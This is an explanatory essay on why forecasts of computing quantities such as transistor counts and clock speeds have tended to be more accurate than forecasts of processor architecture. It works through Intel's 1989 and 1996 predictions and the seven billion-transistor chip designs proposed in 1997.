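# Why forecasts of computing power have often been more accurate than forecasts of computer architecture

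## The two kinds of forecast and how to check them

Forecasts about computing hardware come in two main kinds. Some predict a quantity, such as how many transistors (microscopic electronic switches) a future chip will have, or how much calculation a thousand dollars will buy. Others predict the design of the machines that will do the calculating. People in the field have long suspected that the first kind is easier to get right.

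In September 1997 the magazine *Computer* devoted an issue to the processors of the next 15 years. In *Billion-Transistor Architectures*, the guest editors, Burger and Goodman (1997), treated future transistor counts and clock speeds as almost settled. They cited a 1994 roadmap in which the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, predicted processors with 800 million transistors by 2010, running at more than 2 gigahertz (two billion clock cycles a second). They were less sure how designers would arrange those transistors, and surveyed seven rival proposals. For 2010, Intel's timeline lists a processor with 1.16 billion transistors and a clock speed of 3.8 gigahertz, so the association's transistor forecast, made 16 years earlier, was about 30 percent too low.

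Burger and Goodman wrote, "Technology trends are generally easier to predict than their effects," but they added that estimates of trends can also be badly wrong. Testing their claim requires specifying what each forecast predicts and what counts as a miss.

### Quantities that look alike

A forecast of "computing power" may concern a physical quantity, speed or price-performance. Physical quantities include the number of transistors on a chip and the line width, which is the size of the finest features a factory can print. Older forecasts give speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and newer ones usually give it in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on fractional numbers that a machine performs each second. Price-performance is speed per dollar of hardware. Compute, as a noun, is the amount of calculation a machine can do or has done. The other kind of forecast concerns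 architecture, which is how a computer's hardware is organised: its instruction set, the number and kind of its processors, and how they share memory. AI researchers use the word in a different sense when they speak of a model's architecture.

Two chips from NVIDIA, the main supplier of hardware for AI, show how differently transistor count, speed and performance per dollar can grow. The chip in the P100, from 2016, has about 15.3 billion transistors, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Pascal GPU Architecture Preview*. NVIDIA gives 208 billion for Blackwell Ultra, the chip in its GB300 of 2025, which is nearly 14 times as many. Yet the research organisation Epoch AI puts the GB300's speed at roughly 200 times the P100's, its price at 5.5 times after inflation, and its performance per dollar at about 37 times. A forecaster in 2016 who predicted the transistor count perfectly and assumed that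 speed would rise in proportion would have underestimated the speed by a factor of about 15. Someone who predicted the speed exactly but assumed the price would stay the same would have overestimated performance per dollar more than fivefold.

Much of the extra speed per transistor came from a change of design. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the Tensor Cores that NVIDIA introduced in 2017, which are circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers together. The first version performed 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, compared with one for an ordinary core. Epoch AI's figures are peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs often run slower, partly because memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that across NVIDIA's datacenter chips from 2007 to 2025,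 speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double and the release price took about five.

Inflation is a smaller source of error, at least over short periods. Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 percent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025 when adjusted for inflation, and 45 percent more without the adjustment. Over thirty years, a gap of that size would compound to more than a factor of two.

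None of these measures covers algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed result as software and methods improve. Algorithmic progress matters for forecasting what computers will accomplish, but not for forecasting how much compute a dollar buys.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Most of the quantity forecasts are based on two rules. The better known comes from Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) estimated how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost of each one. The number was about 50 at the time and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore extended the trend ten years and predicted 65,000 components by 1975. In the same article, he also made a forecast about architecture, but gave no date for it. He predicted that computers would "be organized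 in completely different ways", perhaps with memory spread throughout the machine.

Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, broke the growth down by source. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a rise of about 65,000-fold. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips, 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to clever circuit and device design, mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface. Moore thought such design could add at most another factor of four, and expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Moore's law is now usually stated at about that rate, as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Albert Yu, the head of Intel's microprocessor business, gave the period as 18 months (Yu (1996), in *The Future of Microprocessors*). Over a decade, doubling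 every year yields a factor of about 1,000, every 18 months about 100, and every two years 32.

Adding transistors does not by itself make a computer faster or keep it cool enough to run. For about three decades, designers could achieve both by following a second rule. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed how to shrink a transistor without spoiling its behaviour. Dividing all its dimensions and voltages by the same factor κ, and multiplying the concentration of impurities added to the silicon by κ, makes it switch κ times faster and use κ² times less power. They made test devices with κ = 5, and the measured currents and voltages scaled much as predicted.

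The reason lies in the formula for the power a chip uses when its transistors switch:

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

Here C is capacitance (roughly, how much electric charge a circuit must move for each volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Each switch uses energy in proportion to CV², and f sets how often that happens. *The Future of Microprocessors* (Borkar and Chien, 2011), which shares its title with Yu's article, describes a typical generation of about two years, in which engineers shrank each dimension by 30 percent. With rounding, the arithmetic is as follows.

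| Quantity | Change in one generation |
|---|---|
| Transistor length and width | × 0.7 |
| Transistors in the same area | 1 ÷ 0.7² ≈ × 2 |
| Capacitance per transistor (C) | × 0.7 |
| Supply voltage (V) | × 0.7 |
| Energy per switch (CV²) | 0.7 × 0.7² ≈ × 0.34 |
| Clock frequency (f) | 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor (CV²f) | 0.34 × 1.4 ≈ × 0.5 |
| Power of the whole chip | 2 × 0.5 = × 1 |

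The chip has twice the transistors, each about 40 percent faster, and draws the same power as before. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) shows more generally that power per unit of area changes by a factor of κ² × (1/κ) × κ × (1/κ)², which equals 1 for any value of κ.

Borkar and Chien add Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a single processor's performance rises with the square root of its number of transistors. Doubling the transistors gives another factor of 1.4, for a total of about 2. In practice the gain was often somewhat less, because it was hard to produce a new design every generation. Still, this is how people came to treat a law about transistor counts as a law about speed. The link depended on lowering the voltage, which is squared in the formula for power. If the voltage stays the same, the same shrink doubles the chip's power (2 × 0.7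 × 1.4), and Dennard scaling failed in the mid-2000s for roughly this reason.

### What an architecture forecast is about

An instruction set is the list of commands a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Software makers translate each program into the commands of a particular set, and the translated program will not run directly on a chip with a different set. A new machine's instruction set therefore determines what existing software it can use.

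Instruction-level parallelism means running several instructions from one program at once inside a single processor. A pipeline works like an assembly line, starting each instruction before the previous one is finished, and a processor can also start several instructions in the same clock cycle. To avoid idle cycles, the processor predicts which way the program will branch and discards the work if the prediction was wrong. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, dates this approach from 1982 to 2005. Processors went from needing four to ten cycles per instruction to completing four or more instructions per cycle, and the hardware and the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) found the parallelism without the programmer's help.

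A core is one complete processor on a chip, and a multicore chip has several. Hennessy puts the multicore era at 2005 to 2017. Adding cores is easy for the chip designer, but the programmer has to divide the work among them, and some work can't be divided. By Amdahl's law, a program that must do a fraction s of its work in sequence runs at most 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n) times faster on n cores. If s is a tenth, 64 cores make the program less than nine times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

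A GPU, or graphics processing unit, takes parallelism much further. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which involves applying the same operation to many numbers at once. AI arithmetic does this too, since it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and GPUs are now the main source of compute for AI.

The number of cores is an awkward case. It is a quantity, and forecasts of it can be scored with a ratio, but it belongs with architecture because it describes how the machine is organised.

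### Turning a miss into years

Most quantity forecasts extrapolate a trend. The forecaster measures a past rate of change and extends it, usually on a logarithmic scale, where steady percentage growth makes a straight line. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit the curve $Y = \alpha e^{\beta t}$ to their data, with t in years, so the yearly growth rate is $e^{\beta} - 1$ and the doubling time is $\ln 2 / \beta$. They put the growth in 16-bit speed among the fastest GPUs at 68.7 percent a year, which is a doubling every 1.32 years.

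To score such a forecast, divide the forecast value F by the actual value A. A ratio of 1 is a perfect score. Because the errors can be large in either direction, the logarithm is often handier: $\log_{10}(F/A)$ gives the error in orders of magnitude, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. If the quantity doubles every T years, the same error in time is

$$\text{error in years} = T \times \log_2(F/A)$$

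A negative result means that the world was ahead of the forecaster.

Burger and Goodman's example of a bad trend estimate is a convenient test of the formula. In 1989 Intel's forecasters expected the company's processors to run at 100 MIPS in 1996, but Yu reported the actual figure as 400. The ratio of forecast to actual is 0.25, so the forecast was 0.6 of an order of magnitude too low. A factor of four is two doublings, which puts the forecast three years behind if performance doubled every 18 months, or four years behind if it doubled every two years. A table of Intel chips from Princeton University also allows a direct check, because it lists the 1993 Pentium at 100 MIPS, three years before the forecast date. Looking up the year when the forecast value was reached is better when the records allow it, because it requires no assumption about the doubling time T. The formula is useful when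 records are patchy or the value has not yet been reached.

When the formula is needed, T has to be the doubling time of the quantity being forecast, at the time in question. Slides by Burger show single-processor speed growing by 52 percent a year at its fastest and by 20 percent a year later on. A forecast that misses by a factor of four is off by 3.3 years at the first rate and 7.6 years at the second. An earlier Epoch AI study found that GPU price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, so the same miss there equals 4.9 years. The 1994 roadmap's figure of 800 million transistors, compared with 1.16 billion, was off by 0.16 orders of magnitude, or about one year at a two-year doubling time.

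The length of the forecast matters too. Missing by a factor of four after seven years means misjudging each year's growth factor by about 22 percent. Over twenty years, a yearly error of only about 7 percent produces the same miss.

An architecture forecast is usually scored as right or wrong, not as a ratio, according to whether the named design came to dominate its market by the stated date. The forecaster must therefore have named a design and a date, which rules out Moore's remark of 1965. The test is also harsh, because a design that becomes dominant five years late counts as a miss, whereas a quantity that arrives five years late counts as an error of five years. It is unclear whether the two kinds of score can be compared at all. The result can also depend on the date of the check. When Burger and Goodman (2004) revisited the seven designs of 1997 in *Billion-Transistor Architectures: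 There and Back Again*, none had become dominant, but less than half of the 15 years had passed.

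## Intel's forecasts of its own processors, 1989 and 1996

Intel's low figure of 100 MIPS for 1996 was part of a larger forecast. In October 1989, Patrick Gelsinger, Paolo Gargini, Gerhard Parker and Albert Yu of Intel described the microprocessor they expected in 2000. In 1996, Yu checked their forecast against the chips Intel was selling and made a new forecast for 2006. Intel had an advantage over most forecasters because it would design the chips itself.

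### The processor of 2000, as seen from 1989

In *Microprocessors circa 2000* (1989), Gelsinger, Gargini and colleagues projected 50 million transistors on a one-square-inch chip. Intel's newest processor then, the 486, had 1.2 million, so they expected the number to double about every two years. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), Gelsinger wrote that they had applied Moore's law and extended 20 years of trend data.

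Intel based its forecast of the design on a rule that every idea that had proved useful in mainframes and minicomputers either had migrated to the microprocessor or would do so. Tech Monitor's 1990 report on Intel's plans gave some of the company's examples. Mainframes had memory-management hardware in the 1970s, and Intel later put it in the 80286. Paged virtual memory, which lets programs use more memory than the machine physically has, had moved from minicomputers to most commercial microprocessors. Intel thought a feature migrated when it removed the next bottleneck. Large computers already ran several processors side by side, so Intel expected to put several processors on one chip. The rule gave no date for this, so Intel took the date from its transistor forecast, which showed when there would be room.

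Intel called the planned chip Micro 2000. Tech Monitor's breakdown is for a version with up to 100 million transistors, which Intel expected some time after the 50-million version:

| Part of the chip | Transistors |
|---|---|
| Four processors | 20 million |
| Two vector units, which apply one operation to a whole list of numbers | 10 million |
| Cache, fast memory for data the processors are likely to need soon | 40 million |
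| Graphics, video and other parts of the user interface | 20 million |
| Self-testing | 5 million |
| Connection to the rest of the computer | 2 million |

Each processor would run at 250 MHz and reach about 700 MIPS, or nearly three instructions per clock cycle. The four together would reach 2,000 MIPS. Perfect sharing of the work would have given 2,800, so Intel was apparently allowing for some loss.

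### Transistor counts

The table below compares the main figures from Yu's *The Future of Microprocessors* with what happened later. The actual figures for 1996 are Yu's, for the Pentium Pro. Those for 2000 are for the Pentium 4, which Intel (2000) launched that November. Those for 2006 are for the Core 2 line, which Intel (2006) launched in July with two cores per chip. The fastest model, the Core 2 Extreme, ran at 2.93 GHz, and the fastest Core 2 Duo ran at 2.66 GHz.

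| Target year | Quantity | Forecast | Made in | Actual | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Transistors | 8 million | 1989 | 6 million | 1.33 |
| 1996 | Clock speed | 150 MHz | 1989 | 200 MHz | 0.75 |
| 1996 | Speed | 100 MIPS | 1989 | 400 MIPS | 0.25 |
| 2000 | Transistors | 50 million | 1989 | 42 million | 1.19 |
| 2000 | Transistors | 40 million | 1996 | 42 million | 0.95 |
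| 2000 | Clock speed | 250 MHz | 1989 | 1.5 GHz | 0.17 |
| 2000 | Clock speed | 900 MHz | 1996 | 1.5 GHz | 0.60 |
| 2006 | Transistors | 350 million | 1996 | 291 million | 1.20 |
| 2006 | Clock speed | 4 GHz | 1996 | 2.93 GHz | 1.37 |

The two transistor forecasts made ten or more years ahead were both about 20 percent too high, an error of about six months if transistor counts double every two years. Yu's article is inconsistent about 2006. Its closing paragraph gives close to 400 million transistors, which would be 37 percent too high, still a good result for a ten-year forecast.

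The accuracy of Intel's 1989 transistor forecast depends on whether a separate cache chip counts as part of the processor. That September, Dave House, an Intel vice president, predicted that a chip called the 686 would have 22 million transistors and appear in late 1995 or early 1996. Intel released it in November 1995 as the Pentium Pro. *Vendors Take Their Best Shots* (1997), a review of old forecasts by the trade publisher MicroDesign Resources, called House's prediction "awesomely accurate" and listed the Pentium Pro at 21 million transistors. But that total includes the cache chip. Intel's *Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide* lists 5.5 million transistors for the Pentium Pro, a quarter of House's forecast.

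The forecast of 50 million transistors for 2000 was also close partly because two larger errors cancelled out. Gelsinger and colleagues expected a chip of one square inch, or 645 square millimetres. Hinton, Sager and colleagues give the Pentium 4's area as 217 square millimetres in *The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor*. The chip had a third of the expected area, and its transistors were packed 2.5 times as densely as forecast. Yu's table gives the 1989 forecast as a square 1.2 inches on a side, which would make both errors larger. Finer lines explain only a little of the extra density. Yu's table gives a forecast line width of 0.2 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) for 2000, and Intel made the Pentium 4 at 0.18, which would increase density by a factor of about 1.2.

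The forecast for line width was exactly right for 1996, at 0.35 microns, and close for 2000. Yu forecast 0.1 microns for 2006, but by then Intel was making the Core 2 at 0.065 microns.

### Why speed beat the forecast

The speed forecast was off by a factor of four after seven years, the largest error in Yu's table, even though manufacturing had advanced about as expected. Yu attributed the gap to design. New circuit techniques and microarchitecture (the internal design of a processor, which can change while the instruction set stays the same) had raised the clock speed, instruction-level parallelism had increased, and compilers had improved.

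By Yu's figures, the forecast processor would deliver 100 MIPS at 150 MHz, or two-thirds of an instruction per cycle, while the Pentium Pro delivered 400 MIPS at 200 MHz, or two instructions per cycle. Roughly, the higher clock speed accounts for a factor of 1.33 and the additional instructions per cycle for a factor of 3. Most of the performance beyond the forecast therefore came from instruction-level parallelism.

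By 2000 the larger error was in clock speed, which had reached six times the 250 MHz forecast in 1989. Looking back on that forecast in 2001, Gelsinger wrote that clock speeds had risen 50-fold in a decade, and attributed a factor of about 13 to manufacturing and 4 to microarchitecture. The forecast implied a rise of only eight to ten times from the 25 and 33 MHz versions of the 486, so it in effect allowed for somewhat less than the gain from manufacturing alone and for no gain from design. Shrinking transistors would explain only part of Gelsinger's factor for manufacturing, since narrowing lines from 1.0 to 0.18 microns makes transistors only 5.6 times faster under Dennard scaling.

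Hinton and colleagues explain that designers can raise the clock speed without changing the manufacturing process by dividing the processor's pipeline into more stages, so that each stage has less to do. The pipeline for recovering from a wrongly predicted branch had 20 stages in the Pentium 4, compared with 10 in the Pentium III. Hinton and colleagues estimated that, with the same manufacturing process, the Pentium 4's design ran at 2.5 times the frequency of the 486's. That is well below Gelsinger's factor of 4, although both estimates came from Intel in 2001. The longer pipeline also wastes more cycles whenever a prediction is wrong. In the paper's example, a 50 percent higher frequency might make a processor only 30 percent faster.

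Clock speed therefore exaggerates how far ahead of the forecast the Pentium 4 was. One published table lists it at about 1,700 MIPS, 2.4 times the 700 MIPS that Intel had forecast for a single processor. Yu and Gelsinger both judged the forecast by its single-processor figure (which Gelsinger gave as 750) and concluded that it had been far too low. But the 1989 article also projected over 2,000 MIPS for the whole chip, which it expected to have four processors. That was only about 20 percent too high, even though Intel instead built a chip with one faster processor. MIPS is a crude measure, however, because the number of instructions in a job varies from one processor to another.

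In 1996 Yu raised the clock speed forecast for 2000 from 250 to 900 MHz, which was still too low. The forecast of 4 GHz for 2006 was too high, though how much too high depends on the chip. Intel was still releasing Pentium 4s at 3.8 GHz that year, within about 5 percent of the forecast, while its newer and better processors ran at less than 3 GHz. Steady growth from 900 MHz in 2000 to 4 GHz in 2006 would have reached about 2.4 GHz in 2004, but Intel lists a 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 from that year, and its top clock speed was no higher in 2006.

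Yu forecast performance on real programs more accurately than clock speed. Yu expected the score on a standard benchmark of integer programs to rise from 60 in 2000 to 500 in 2006, or by 42 percent a year. By 2006 the industry was using a newer version of the benchmark, on which Intel reported 535 for the Pentium 4 at its launch and 3,099 for the Core 2 Extreme, a rise of about 36 percent a year. Clock speed had only doubled, so most of the gain again came from doing more in each cycle.

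### Compatibility and cost

Gelsinger, Yu and their colleagues got one part of their 1989 architecture forecast right when they said that new processors must run existing software. Yu thought this was even more important in 1996. Companies owned large and growing collections of programs, and he doubted they would switch to incompatible hardware unless it made their systems at least twice as fast. Tech Monitor reported that Intel also expected compatibility to become easier to provide, because larger chips would have more room for it.

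The Pentium 4, for example, has a decoder that translates the old, complicated instructions into simpler internal operations, according to Hinton and colleagues. The processor stores the translated operations and reuses them, so it can skip the decoder most of the time. The Core 2 kept the same instruction set and added 64-bit computing, which lets a processor use more memory. In 2008, Gelsinger told reporters that compatibility had "trumped every other aspect of technology" over Intel's 40 years, according to InternetNews' *Intel’s Gelsinger Mulls Past Missteps, Future Plans*. However, this successful architecture forecast was about a feature that would stay the same.

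Intel's economic expectations were much less accurate than its technical ones. The factories that made the 386 in 1986 cost $200 million each, while the Pentium Pro needed one costing $2 billion, a doubling about every three years. Yu wrote that nobody had expected costs to rise so much, but gave no 1989 cost forecast, so the size of the error is unknown. The price of testing machines rose from $50,000 to more than $5 million. Yu also cut the transistor forecast for 2000 from 50 million to 40 million to keep the chip affordable, but said the technology would have allowed the larger number.

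Intel could afford such factories because it sold far more processors than it had expected. While designing the Pentium, it expected to sell about three million in 1995, but shipments came to nearly 60 million. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 20, a bigger miss than any in Yu's table. Yu argued that sales on this scale would pay for the research and factories needed to keep up with Moore's law. The table doesn't include price forecasts, so it can't show how well Intel would have predicted speed per dollar.

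### Several processors on one chip

By 1996 Yu could see that the forecast of several processors on one chip was not coming true. Designers had instead built more parallelism into a single processor. The Pentium could work on two streams of integer instructions at once and the Pentium Pro on three.

The Pentium 4 had enough transistors for the four processors in the Micro 2000 plan, which at 5 million each would have used less than half of its 42 million. Intel instead used them for one faster processor, which sped up existing programs without anyone having to rewrite them.

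Yu expected processors in 2006 to continue the same trends, with higher clock speeds and more parallelism, which compilers and software libraries would help to exploit. Yu no longer forecast multiple processors, but did not rule them out.

In 2001 Gelsinger revived the idea of putting more than one processor on a chip. Under Pollack's rule, enlarging a single processor was a poor use of chip area, whereas adding a second would nearly double the speed on work that divides easily, such as handling many separate transactions. Gelsinger thought this approach suited servers best, and listed it with other options such as larger caches and special-purpose circuits.

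Intel's first dual-core chip for PCs, the Pentium D, followed in May 2005, after its rival AMD had already released one. Intel lists a desktop chip with four cores, the number in the Micro 2000 plan, from January 2007. The 1989 forecast was therefore right about the move to multiple cores but about seven years early. Yu had dropped multiple cores from his 1996 forecast for 2006, yet multicore chips were on sale by 2005. Intel expected dual-core chips to make up more than three-quarters of its shipments of mainstream and high-performance desktop processors by the end of 2006.

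Yu's 1996 forecast was still partly right about design. Each core of a Core 2 could complete up to four instructions per cycle, so parallelism inside the processor had kept growing alongside the number of processors. Yu was wrong about voltage, expecting it to fall "well below 1 V". The laptop versions of the Core 2 Duo ran at 1.04 to 1.3 volts, according to Intel. Yu had warned that power was an area "crying out for breakthrough thinking", and in the mid-2000s the heat from ever-faster clocks pushed the industry towards multicore chips. Gelsinger admitted in 2008 that Intel had kept to the old approach one generation too long.

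## Seven designs for the billion-transistor chip, 1997

While Intel was using its extra transistors to make single processors faster, computer architects in universities were debating what should come next. The debate began at a conference in 1996, and Doug Burger and James Goodman of the University of Wisconsin devoted the September 1997 issue of *Computer* to it. According to their introduction, *Billion-Transistor Architectures*, the contributors assumed that within 15 years a chip would hold more than a billion transistors, and that wires would become so slow compared with transistors that a signal might need as many as 20 clock cycles to cross the chip. Burger and Goodman took their transistor counts and clock speeds from the chip industry's 1994 roadmap, which also projected that chips would draw up to 180 watts by 2010.

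Burger and Goodman called their technology predictions "not controversial", but thought the implications for architecture certainly were. They ordered the seven proposals roughly from designs that would run existing programs unchanged to designs that would need new ways of programming. Slow wires, better compilers, more parallel workloads and the rising cost of checking a design would push the industry towards new ways of programming, while the need to run old software would hold it back.

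### What each group proposed

The most conservative proposal was the advanced superscalar processor. A superscalar processor starts several instructions in the same clock cycle, and the best chips of 1997 could start four. In *One Billion Transistors, One Uniprocessor, One Chip*, Patt, Patel and colleagues (1997) proposed starting 16 or 32. Only about 60 million transistors would execute instructions, and most of the others would go into caches and branch predictors that kept the processor supplied with instructions and data. The design depended on ordinary programs having enough instruction-level parallelism to use that capacity. Their own simulations gave some reason for doubt, since the gains flattened out at the greatest widths even with perfect caches and branch prediction.

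In *Superspeculative Microarchitecture for Beyond AD 2000*, Lipasti and Shen (1997) thought that widening the processor would not be enough. In their simulations, a conventional design levelled off at slightly over four instructions per cycle, however wide they made it, because an instruction that needs another's result has to wait for it. Their superspeculative processor would predict the result from earlier values, continue, and redo the work if the prediction was wrong. They estimated that it could complete 7.3 instructions per cycle in practice and 9 at best.

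The trace processor would also run one program at a time, but on several small processing elements. *Trace Processors* (Smith and Vajapeyam 1997) proposed hardware that would record the paths a program took, cut them into traces of 8 to 32 instructions, and send each trace to a different element. Most data would then travel only short distances. Smith and Vajapeyam expected this design to complete 16 or more instructions per cycle and become "widely used" as the next generation of processors.

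Simultaneous multithreading came from a team at the University of Washington and Digital Equipment Corporation. Tullsen, Eggers and Levy recall in *Retrospective* that wide processors rarely started as many instructions as they could, and that the share of capacity in use seemed to be falling as fast as the width was rising. Their design filled the unused slots with instructions from other threads, which are sequences of instructions that can run alongside one another. It needed only small changes to an existing superscalar processor, and the team expected to see processors built this way "in the near future".

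Of the seven designs, the chip multiprocessor was the closest to today's multicore chips. *A Single-Chip Multiprocessor* (Hammond, Nayfeh and Olukotun, 1997) proposed putting eight simple processors on one chip, each able to start two instructions per cycle. A processor's area grows roughly with the square of its width, the number of instructions it can start per cycle, so the eight would take up about as much room as a single processor of width 12 but could start 16 instructions per cycle in total. The design depended on programmers and compilers dividing enough of the work into threads.

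*Scalable processors in the billion-transistor era* (Kozyrakis, Perissakis and colleagues, 1997), from Berkeley, expected memory to be the main obstacle. *A Case for Intelligent RAM* (Patterson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) estimated that the gap between processor speed and memory speed was growing by 50 percent a year, which compounds to a factor of 57 in ten years. The Berkeley group proposed a design called vector IRAM, in which the processor chip would also hold DRAM, the dense memory that computers use as main memory, to supply data to vector units. The group counted on future programs consisting largely of work that suits vectors.

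MIT's Raw machine departed furthest from existing practice. It divided the chip into 128 identical tiles, each with a simple processor, some memory and a little logic that software could reconfigure. The compiler would decide what each tile did and when data moved between tiles, which hardware did in other designs. Its designers thought it would be useful first for signal processing and could overtake conventional processors at general-purpose work in 10 to 15 years.

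Simulation could not show which of these designs was best, because the results depended on the workload. Hammond and colleagues compared their chip multiprocessor with a superscalar and a multithreaded processor, both of width 12. On a file-compression program that ran as a single thread, the two wide processors were 43 percent faster than a simple processor of width two, while the chip multiprocessor was no faster because seven of its eight processors were idle. On a mix of separate programs, the chip multiprocessor was eight times as fast as the simple processor, the multithreaded design nearly seven times, and the superscalar only 1.35 times.

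The University of Washington group ranked the designs in the opposite order. They found simultaneous multithreading faster by an average of 60 percent on parallel programs, the kind best suited to a chip multiprocessor. They had compared designs with the same hardware resources, which a multithreaded processor can assign to whichever thread needs them, while a multiprocessor divides them up permanently. Hammond and colleagues had compared designs of similar area, so the space saved by using simple processors counted in their design's favor. They conceded that multithreading was superior "from a purely architectural point of view". Their case depended on wire delays and design effort, which they found difficult to quantify and left out of the simulation.

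### The hardware forecast against real chips

The table compares the 1994 roadmap's forecast for 2010 with Intel's specifications for four of its chips. The power figures for the real chips are the heat that Intel told computer makers to design their cooling for.

| | Year | Cores | Transistors | Clock speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap forecast | 2010 | – | 800 million | over 2 GHz | up to 180 W |
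| Core 2 Extreme | 2006 | 2 | 291 million | 2.93 GHz | 75 W |
| Itanium 2 (server) | 2006 | 2 | 1.72 billion | 1.6 GHz | 104 W |
| Core i7-980X | 2010 | 6 | 1.17 billion | 3.33 GHz | 130 W |
| Xeon X7560 (server) | 2010 | 8 | 2.3 billion | 2.26 GHz | 130 W |

The transistor forecast was good for desktop chips. The Core 2's 291 million transistors in 2006 fit well with the roadmap's intermediate figure of 350 million for 2007, which Smith and Vajapeyam quoted. The forecast looks worse for the largest server chips. The Xeon had nearly three times the expected number in 2010, an error of about three years if counts double every two years, and the Itanium 2 had passed 800 million four years early. Server chips carried much larger caches, and cache is the easiest part of a chip to enlarge.

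The clock speed forecast is harder to score. Both 2010 chips ran at more than 2 GHz, as predicted, and at less than 4 GHz. But Intel was already selling a 2 GHz Pentium 4 in August 2001, so by date the forecast was nine years too cautious. The two measures give different results because clock speeds rose faster than forecast and then stopped rising, and the roadmap had predicted neither change. A reviewer in 2004 would have called the forecast far too low, but by 2010 it looked reasonable again. The roadmap's 1999 edition raised the figure to 10 GHz for 2011.

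IBM's Ravi Nair attributed the good record of the early roadmaps to "self-fulfilling" projections, which chipmakers and their suppliers used for planning and coordinated their work to meet (*Effect of increasing chip density on the evolution of computer architectures*, 2002). This explanation fits line widths and transistor counts better than clock speed, which also depended on how each company designed its processors.

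### Power in 1997 and in 2004

Burger and Goodman reviewed the special issue in March 2004, in a sequel with the same main title, *Billion-Transistor Architectures*. They concluded that designers had emphasised clock speed more than the contributors had predicted, and that power constraints had taken on an "unforeseen importance". Yet they had written in the first paragraph of their 1997 introduction that minimising power and heat would be "paramount".

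The two statements are easier to reconcile given how the contributors chose their designs. Hammond and colleagues ranked wire delay as the most important problem and design complexity second. Smith and Vajapeyam listed the forces that would shape processors as the number of transistors, wire delay, and the cost of design and testing. Neither list includes power, and neither do the four trends that Burger and Goodman used to arrange the proposals. Burger and Goodman mentioned the roadmap's 180 watts only to joke that the computer of 2010 could double as a barbecue grill. People knew that chips would run hot, but they did not expect heat to determine which designs were possible.

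The 1997 introduction said that power would matter "despite reduced voltage levels", so Burger and Goodman were counting on voltages to keep falling. When voltages stopped falling fast enough, the wide designs were in trouble. Lipasti and Shen had estimated the size of their processor's central logic by scaling up an existing chip of width four with two million transistors:

$$\left(\frac{32}{4}\right)^2 \times 2\ \text{million} = 128\ \text{million}$$

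That is 64 times the logic for a processor that could start eight times as many instructions. The extra transistors would mostly predict, check and move data, all of which takes energy. Memory cells in a cache also take up room, but most are idle in any given cycle.

Some architects saw the problem well before 2004. In November 1998, Kozyrakis and Patterson graded most of the rival designs on two sets of tasks in *A New Direction for Computer Architecture Research*. For ordinary desktop programs, they rated the wide superscalar, trace and multithreaded processors above the chip multiprocessor. On energy, they gave those three a minus and the chip multiprocessor a neutral grade, so an energy test would have favoured the design that later spread. They included energy because, nine years before the first iPhone, they expected people to carry a single pocket device that combined a phone, camera,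 computer and games machine, with a processor using less than one watt.

### What became of the seven designs

None of the seven designs was dominant by 2004. But Burger and Goodman correctly argued that, with clock speeds nearing a limit, further improvement must come mainly from doing more things at once, on hardware that did not make impossible demands on programmers. In July 2004, Burger, Keckler and colleagues proposed a new design of their own in *Scaling to the End of Silicon with EDGE Architectures*, but it did not enter mainstream processors either.

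The chip multiprocessor won soon afterwards. IBM's POWER4 had put two cores on a chip with more than 170 million transistors in 2001, and Nair called it a step towards chips with many simple processors. Dual-core PC chips followed in 2005, and by 2010 new server chips commonly had eight cores, the number in the Stanford proposal. But each core was far more complex than the simple processors Hammond and colleagues had in mind. They had also expected parallelising compilers and more experienced programmers to make dividing programs into threads less daunting. That remained difficult, but the industry switched anyway because heat had ruled out the alternative.

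Simultaneous multithreading also spread, as a feature of each core. In *Simultaneous Multithreaded Processors*, a 2001 lecture, Eggers, Levy and colleagues named Compaq first among the companies adopting it, but Compaq gave up its Alpha processors that year. Intel brought the technique to market in 2002 as Hyper-Threading. The researchers had promised speeds two to four times those of a superscalar processor for 10 percent more hardware. Intel's version ran two threads instead of the eight they had proposed, and Intel reported gains of up to 30 percent for less than 5 percent more chip area. The Xeon in the table has eight cores with two threads each. The researchers had also suggested combining the two approaches, with 20 to 40 multithreaded processors side by side on a billion-transistor chip.

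Nobody built a mainstream processor that started 16 or 32 instructions per cycle. The Core 2 could complete four, and even in the mid-2020s the widest mainstream cores decode about ten. Parts of the wide designs did reach the market. All three groups that wanted one large processor for a single program recommended a trace cache, which stores instructions in the order they last ran. The Pentium 4 kept its translated instructions in a trace cache, but Intel dropped it from the Core 2. The Core 2 does predict whether a read from memory can safely go ahead of an earlier write, which is related to a technique that Lipasti and Shen proposed. Their central idea, predicting data values, took much longer to reach the market. Security researchers reported in 2025 that Apple's M3 chip, from 2023, predicts some of the values it loads from memory.

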